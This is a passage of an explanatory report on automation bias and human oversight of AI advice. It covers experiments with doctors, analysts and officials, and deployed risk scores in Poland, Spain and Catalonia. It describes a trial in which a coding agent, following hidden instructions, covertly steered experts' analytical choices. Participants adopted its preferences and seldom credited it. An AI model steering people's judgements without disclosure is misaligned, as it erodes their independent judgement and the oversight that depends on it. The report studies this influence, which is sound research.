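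To test whether people give advice more weight because they believe a machine produced it, an experimenter would give everyone the same advice and tell half of them that it came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI. If, for example, doctors scored 70% with wrong advice from a "colleague" and 60% with the same advice from an "AI", the belief that a machine produced it would account for 10 percentage points of harm. The experimenter would also need to test correct advice under both labels. If doctors also gained more from correct advice when it was labelled as AI, they would be giving AI more weight in general. If they gained no more from it, the label would have made them worse at catching errors, which would be a more serious finding.

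The pathology study had no such comparison. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, and compare this with the usual shift of about 30% for advice in general. They suggest this means people may adopt algorithmic advice more readily than human advice. The gap is suggestive, but it could have several causes because the figures come from different experiments with different tasks.

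### The same advice under two labels

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, who in the third were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

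The result shows only that the word "algorithm" did not increase deference in a written scenario, among people who could see conflicting evidence. The participants may have deferred too much to both sources, so the result doesn't show that they used the prediction well.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in the second study, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, but not among the civil servants in the third. The third study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on an algorithm had wrongly treated many families as fraudsters. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but untested, because the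 two studies differed in the type of participant as well as the date.

An overall switch rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a fraud unit's officers doubt the system's flags on 100 claimants from a stigmatised minority and 100 other claimants. They defer to the system in 90 of the minority cases and 70 of the others. The overall switch rate is 80%, the same as if they had deferred in 80 cases from each group. Even if the algorithm were equally accurate for both groups, human review would introduce a bias that the score did not have, because officers would overrule fewer of the flags they doubted when the claimant was from the minority.

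Other experiments suggest that the label's effect depends on what people believe about the machine. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* gave more than 1,100 crowd workers equivalent advice labelled as coming from either AI or a group of other people. Whether the workers took the advice into account depended on whether they thought AI or people were better at the task. When they did, they moved about as far towards it under either label.

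Over-reliance also varies with knowledge of AI, but not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some reviewers more likely to over-rely on AI, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

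An AI label on the work can also make experts intervene more, as Goulas and colleagues found in a grading experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. More intervention can come from general suspicion of machines as well as from closer reading, so a regulator that counts overrides could mistake suspicion for careful review.

Together, these experiments give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu considerable support. Depending on the group and task, people defer to machines more than to other people, about as much, or occasionally less. Greater deference to machines could still occur in a real office, where a machine, unlike a colleague, answers every query instantly, presents every answer with the same confidence, and processes every file. Experimenters deliberately remove these differences when they hold the advice constant and change only its label.

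### Advice chosen by coin flip

The experiments with planted errors all require questions that have a correct answer. Much professional work has no single correct answer, because the evidence supports more than one reasonable choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial on such choices in October 2026. Its summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they delegate work to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing and running code.

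For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment has caused. According to a report in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026), all the participants could program and had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

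Fifty of them spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had enrolled in an advisory programme, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to everyone or close it. The board required a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. That left the analyst with four choices to make before giving a recommendation.

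| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time among enrolled and other farms | Direct comparison of farms, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |

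Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each participant, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and in the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent which options to favour. They also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other option, according to the German site KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). Participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

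On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so an analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time, and the baseline is 50%. The paper's main estimate is that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, its advice determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and they matched it half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

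Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed, a difference of 53 percentage points.

KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions, so there was usually no first judgement to overturn. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

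#### The final recommendation

The fifth coin flip had a smaller effect. Participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With 50 participants, the estimate is imprecise. The p-value implies a plausible range of roughly zero to 35 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a direct influence from the agent at this stage.

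The advice had probably had most of its effect by then. In an analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether each participant would recommend extending or closing the programme. They were right for 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 61%. The difference amounts to about ten people at most, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The earlier flips are predictive because an analyst who has accepted a measure, a method, a set of farms and a weighting already has an estimate, and comparing it with the board's threshold largely determines the recommendation.

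This matters for laws that depend on whether a person made the final decision. A benefits officer may freely approve or refuse a claim after the system has already chosen which income to count and over what period. The override rate on the final decision would not measure that influence.

#### Influence without a correct answer

The coin flip was unrelated to the data, the participants' opinions or the merits of the options, so any systematic difference in the participants' choices came from the agent's preference. Researchers can therefore measure the agent's influence without knowing which option was right.

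For the same reason, the trial cannot show over-reliance. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a sound argument for one of them did nothing wrong. But the same analyst would probably have accepted an equally sound argument for the other option if the coin had landed the other way. The paper does not establish whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, their expertise did not determine the answer, although a client or court paying for that expertise might have assumed it did.

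In ordinary use, the agent's preferences would not be assigned at random, which could make the problem worse. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Fifty analysts who followed randomly assigned preferences would at least disagree with one another, but if they all followed the same default, they would appear to have confirmed one another's findings independently.

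#### Limits of the trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the results. Registering late weakens this protection because early results could in principle have shaped the plan. This is very unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about results near the threshold for statistical significance, such as the one on the final recommendation.

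The agent also had unusual instructions to promote one side, whereas an ordinary assistant might list the advantages of both. The trial used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. People who had spent ten years with the same cooperative might have held firmer views about how to measure its output.

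Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 (*AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, 2026). In the pathology experiment, by contrast, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate protective effect, and the pathologists were judging something they see every week.

The agent seems to have improved the quality of the work, though the evidence is weak. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, which corresponds to 6 of 11 and 3 of 50. It also reports median times of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. However, the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen not to use it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation from the start.

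### People's accounts of their own reliance

After the task, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

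The other 85% did not necessarily deny using the agent's ideas, because people asked why they chose a method tend to give reasons and seldom add where they heard them. The ownership rating also has some basis, since it concerned the recommendation, on which the agent had little direct effect. Still, a reader could not have worked out the agent's role from these answers. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

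The problem predates AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, relied on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and cited the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement instead.

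Professionals may be less reliable than novices at reporting what decided a case, because they have more respectable reasons to give. An experienced benefits officer who has followed a score can cite the rules, the income figures and past cases. These reasons are genuine, but they may not be what settled the claim.

Detailed written reasons are also weaker evidence that an officer thought independently when the system produces arguments, as the agent did in Anthropic's trial. An investigator would need to compare the officer's reasons with the system's output, and even a close match would not prove that the officer copied it, since the officer might have reached the same argument independently.

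### From the experiment to daily work

Experiments show, as office records rarely can, that two groups decided the same case differently because they received different advice. They also show that this happens to trained people who know the system can fail. However, the rates apply only to the conditions in which they were measured.

Experiments usually plant errors far more often than real systems make them. The flight aid failed on 12 events in 100, and the medical advice was wrong in three cases out of six. People who use a system that is wrong once in 200 cases would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Planted errors may also be unrepresentative, because a researcher who invents a wrong diagnosis can make it too obvious or too subtle. This is one reason Rosbach and colleagues used the actual mistakes of a working AI.

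The time available differs just as much. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and the analysts had about an hour for a single problem. A recruiting manager with 400 applications has far less time for each. Rosbach and colleagues did impose a countdown, but they point out that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases, not from a clock on the screen. Someone can work quickly through ten images without becoming as tired or bored as a person on their three-hundredth file.

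Experiments also tend to remove the reviewer's main advantage, which is access to information the system lacks. Participants given a written case usually work from much the same facts as the system, whereas a caseworker may know that the claimant's employer has just gone bankrupt, or may be able to telephone and ask. Participants therefore have fewer good grounds for departing from the advice. Laboratory results may understate what human review can contribute where staff have extra information and time to use it.

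Real consequences could make people more or less likely to follow a bad score. An officer who might ruin a family by following one has more reason to check it than a student earning course credit. But fear of being blamed for a wrong override could make the officer defer to the score, and these experiments with volunteers did not reproduce that fear.

Field experiments remove some of these doubts by testing professionals where they work. The bail trial in Dane County did so, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports one in selective college admissions. Field experiments are slower than simulations and raise an ethical problem that simulations avoid, because nobody should lose a job or go to jail over an error that a researcher planted. An employer could test its own managers by adding a few invented applications to the queue, each with strong answers and a red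 rating. Rejecting them would harm no real candidate, and the rejection rate would apply to the employer's own staff, tool and workload.

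## Trials of measures to keep reviewers independent

If an employer tests its managers by adding strong applications with red ratings to their queue, and they reject most of them, it could explain the ratings to the managers, train them, add a second reviewer, or ask them to judge each application before seeing its rating. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly on doctors, students and online volunteers.

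A measure that makes reviewers reject more wrong scores may not improve their decisions, because it may also make them reject more right ones. In the invented benefits office, officers accepted the score in 85% of the 140 disputed files where it was right and 75% of the 60 where it was wrong. If a new procedure cut acceptance of wrong scores to 60%, the office would gain 9 correct decisions. But if acceptance of right scores also fell to 78%, it would lose about 10, a slight net loss.

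The more accurate the score, the more important it is that a measure makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to follow correct advice. A trial that reports only how often people followed wrong advice can't show whether they got better at recognizing it or just followed less advice overall.

### A first judgement before the score

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by hiding the advice until they have committed to an answer. They can then compare their answer with the advice and should notice when the two conflict.

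Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on people recruited online and included 199 of them in the analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

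When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under cognitive forcing. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these meals, compared with 27% under forcing and 49% without AI. Forcing therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy.

Over all the meals, however, the two groups did about equally well, finding the right ingredient 56% and 57% of the time. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the ingredient roughly 72% of the time, and people under forcing roughly 67%. Forcing gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

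The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a 30-second pause. It also found that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the system was wrong. An employer that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred might pick a less protective one.

Forcing has since failed in at least one task that was more realistic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The failure was clearest among people with a low "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. Such people may therefore benefit least from forcing, even though Ibrahim and colleagues report that they are more likely to over-rely on AI.

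### The heart-sound trial

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a reliable system breaks down. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The instructions stated that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%.

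Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

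Forming a view first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who did so scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these scores are also the rates at which participants disagreed with the AI. In almost half of the cases, people who had already committed to an answer still ended up agreeing with the AI, although some of that agreement came from their own initial mistakes.

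The 13-point gap amounts to little more than one recording per person, and the spread of individual scores implies a plausible range from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial therefore doesn't establish that judging first does harm, but it also gives no sign that the practice protects anyone.

Falling confidence may explain this. In the group that answered first, participants lost confidence in their unaided answers even though their accuracy did not decline, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They apparently took the growing disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong. This was a reasonable inference, because they believed the AI was 96% accurate and never learned which answers were right.

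Few participants realised that the system was failing. Without prompting, 12.5% mentioned declining reliability, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording as an extra warning. They did this only in that block, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the 0% accuracy. The experiment also differed from practice, where systems tend to fail less abruptly and doctors normally have a patient in front of them.

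Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers can detect malfunctions better than individual doctors can, because they can monitor results across many patients. Recording doctors' first judgements could help. If doctors are right 80% of the time alone and make their mistakes independently of the system, they will disagree with a system that is 90% accurate in 26% of cases. If the system's accuracy drops to zero, they will disagree with it in 80% of cases. A hospital could see this increase in its logs even if every doctor blamed themselves for the disagreements.

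### Advice before or after the reviewer's own answer

Other recent trials have also compared seeing the AI's analysis first with answering first, using systems that did not fail. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

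Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant.

The AI scored close to 90% on its own, so the trial mainly measured how readily clinicians took up good advice. Delaying such accurate advice has a downside and can prevent few errors.

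Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' answers influenced the AI. Clinicians who answered first entered their diagnoses into the system before it produced its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinician could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. An office that records first judgements should therefore withhold them from the system that produces the score.

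Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the effect of the order on 623 members of the public, who distinguished melanomas from moles, and on 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. The estimated differences were about half a percentage point for the public and 2 points for the physicians.

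The paper's abstract nevertheless states that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, likewise describes this order as a weak point even for physicians. The main evidence is the number of "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. Showing the AI first raised their share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant after adjustment, and by 19 points among physicians who read explanations from a language model. But each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, so one lucky answer was enough to keep a participant from being counted as deferential.

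Having reviewers answer before they see a system's output seems to change how often they agree with it more reliably than how often they are right. This fits Fogliato and colleagues' study, in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was correct. Recording a first judgement may still be worthwhile to measure reliance or keep skills in use. It is most likely to improve accuracy where reviewers have information that the system lacks.

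### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A system could instead warn reviewers when a particular recommendation is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their earlier trial of planted errors. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

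One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

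*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports in its abstract that physicians given behavioral cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores by about 15 points in the others. But the average would be nearly the same if they raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right.

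The two possibilities would have opposite effects in a clinic. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, a gain of 15 points on those cases alone would raise the average by about 0.8 points. A gain of 20 points on those cases and a loss of 5 on the rest would lower it by almost 4. A trial with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations therefore makes any measure that increases suspicion of the recommendations look better than it would be in ordinary use.

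The traffic light is itself an automated score, so a physician who follows it without reading the case has shifted their reliance from one system to another. This may be an improvement if the light is accurate, but one of the three models used to produce it was GPT-5.1, which also supplied the advice. Models may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all three miss the same kind of error, the light could turn green on the recommendations that most need checking.

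The trial tested both cues together, but *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence about which one mattered. A controlled study of 272 participants compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when it was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The heart-sound trial also suggests that a high overall figure can do harm, since the 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves.

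For a benefits officer, "wrong in 4 of the last 10 claims involving a long hospital stay" would be more useful than "90% accurate". The office could provide such a figure only if it had checked the outcomes of enough similar past claims. A figure based on only ten claims would be very rough.

### When explanations help

An explanation gives the reviewer something to check but also a reason to agree with the machine. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out without help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

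The wording of an explanation can therefore matter more than its length. A benefits officer can check "the March payslip shows £2,400" in seconds by opening the payslip, but would have to go through the whole file to test "the income pattern resembles past overpayments".

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting an AI's prediction to members of the public. The AI was correct on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The figures are percentage-point changes in people's accuracy after they saw the AI's advice.

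| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap of the relevant areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each format that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging it. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, adding the explanation would raise total accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at total accuracy would then choose the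 format that made people most likely to follow the AI's errors.

Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the primary care physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. However, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task, which gives some support to Xu and colleagues' explanation.

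In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested how different written explanations from GPT-4 affected radiologists' accuracy. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others received either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI, and the other two had no clear effect.

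When radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, they gave it as their answer in 63–80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With a bare diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong advice in only about 25–31% of cases. Lists of alternatives are standard medical practice and should discourage doctors from settling on an answer too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities.

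The step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong advice more often than a bare diagnosis did. Part of its advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. The step-by-step version still did better after statistical adjustment for these differences, but its advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong.

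In an older study by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan, explanations also did little to reduce the harm from a systematically biased model. The model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about 9 with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### Training

Training is probably the most common remedy, and regulators expect it. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour course and still followed planted errors. Such a course is therefore not enough, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the course helped.

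Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, but some kinds of training have reduced it. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues that used a flight task, students who had been taught specifically about automation bias made fewer commission errors (following the aid's wrong instructions) but no fewer omission errors (missing problems the aid failed to flag). People who have been warned about bad instructions have a reason to check each one they receive, but they get no prompt to check when the aid misses a problem.

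Seeing an automated system fail may work better than a lecture. In a 2008 laboratory study of process control with only 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some operators see the automation fail during training, and those operators later checked its advice more thoroughly. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a newer pilot that combined both approaches, in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot.

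None of these studies shows how a training course would affect a benefits officer's decisions six months later. To find out, an office would have to train a randomly chosen half of its officers, then compare how the two groups handled correct and incorrect scores from the system they use at work.

### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to examine the evidence. In another flight-task study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable.

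The students were accountable to an experimenter who had no preference for the machine, whereas at work the fear of blame can lead people to follow the score. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Accountability of that kind would encourage doctors to follow the AI.

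An employer that asks for written reasons only when staff override the score creates the same incentive on a smaller scale. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that accepting a score takes as much work as rejecting it. The flight-task result is some laboratory evidence that this could help.

### Planted test errors

Planting known errors in ordinary work makes each check more likely to find an error. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

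In the heart-sound trial, half of the 40 recommendations were wrong, and nobody told participants which ones they should have rejected. Most did not notice that the system was deteriorating, which suggests that encountering errors is not enough. An office that plants errors would need to tell reviewers promptly when they miss one.

Planted errors also take up staff time, and the office has to remove them before anyone acts on them. A team would need to review about 100 planted errors to measure its detection rate to within 10 percentage points, but too many could make reviewers suspicious of correct scores. The strongest test would compare how often teams with and without planted errors catch the genuine mistakes in their caseload, and how often they reject correct scores. The laboratory studies of training and the heart-sound trial did not measure either outcome in a working office.

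### A second reviewer

A second person is an independent check only if their mistakes can differ from the first person's. If two officers each accept a wrong score 75% of the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it about 56% of the time. If both tend to be misled by the same scores, the figure stays close to 75%.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with students working alone on flight tasks. They found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Both crew members saw the same aid, and each could leave the checking to the other.

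The crew study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a second reviewer who sees neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing every file this way would roughly double the work. Xu and colleagues propose a less laborious version, in which the system requests a second human opinion only when its advice has substantially changed the first person's assessment.

In the benefits office, this would mean a second review of the 164 files in which officers switched to the score, about 16% of the caseload. These include all 45 files in which an officer had abandoned a correct answer. The review would miss the 40 files in which the officer and the score were both wrong from the start, and the 21 in which officers wrongly rejected the score. If the second reviewer had the final say, matched the first officers' 82% unaided accuracy and made mistakes unrelated to theirs, the review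 would correct about 37 of the 45 files but wrongly overturn about 21 of the 119 correct switches. However, files that one officer gets wrong are often difficult for the next one too, and Xu and colleagues did not test the proposal.

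## Override rates and outcomes in deployed systems

Unlike most experiments, records from deployed systems cover real cases over months or years, handled by staff with ordinary caseloads and supervisors. They rarely include the judgements staff made before seeing the score, or the correct answers, so researchers usually have to work with the override rate, the share of all cases in which the final decision differs from the score.

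The best-documented records are several years old and come from fairly simple scoring tools, some of which governments have since abolished or changed.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer calculated the profile from 24 items, eight from the registration records and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help. The third, which covered about 30% of people, offered very little, and nobody could appeal against it.

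Counsellors could change the profiling result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry report cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They add that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which makes overrides seem more common than they were. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If a counsellor profiled each of them once, a rate of 0.58% would mean one or two changes per counsellor.

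To override the system, a counsellor had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the override rate at just under 1 in 100 and reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail and also feared repercussions from supervisors. Interviews in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per question.

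In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so a high opinion of the tool doesn't explain the low override rate.

However, counsellors also influenced the other 99.42% of profiles. They chose how to phrase each question, sometimes skipped questions, and decided which listed answer came closest to what the person had said. Homelessness was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic result.

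A counsellor who picks answers to produce a particular profile doesn't need to override it. In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe such workarounds as invisible. The override rate therefore understates how much the counsellors influenced the results. This influence did not necessarily help the unemployed, who never saw which answers the counsellor had ticked and could not correct them.

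Poland's state auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on the narrower ground that the government, not parliament, had decided what data it could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Police and prison risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her a series of questions and enters the answers, and the software returns a risk level from none to extreme. That level guides how closely the police protect her. Officers can raise it if they believe she is in greater danger.

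Officers kept Viogén's automatic result in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. The algorithm auditing organisation Eticas gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, though the two may not be independent measurements. In the other 5%, officers raised the risk level. The 95% would include cases where an officer thought the score was too high but left it unchanged.

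According to an Eticas text in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the level less often when they feel overworked. If so, accuracy can't fully explain the low rate, because a score doesn't become more accurate when the officer is busy. Eticas acknowledges that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

People outside the government have had little chance to check whether officers were right to leave so many scores unchanged. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. The newspaper's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025. The 95% figure therefore describes officers' use of the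 older system.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. Its output goes into the report that informs parole decisions, and as of 2022 the tool directly affected about 7,713 people, according to Euronews (2024). Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter 43 risk factors, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. Professionals make the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in "the great majority of the cases".

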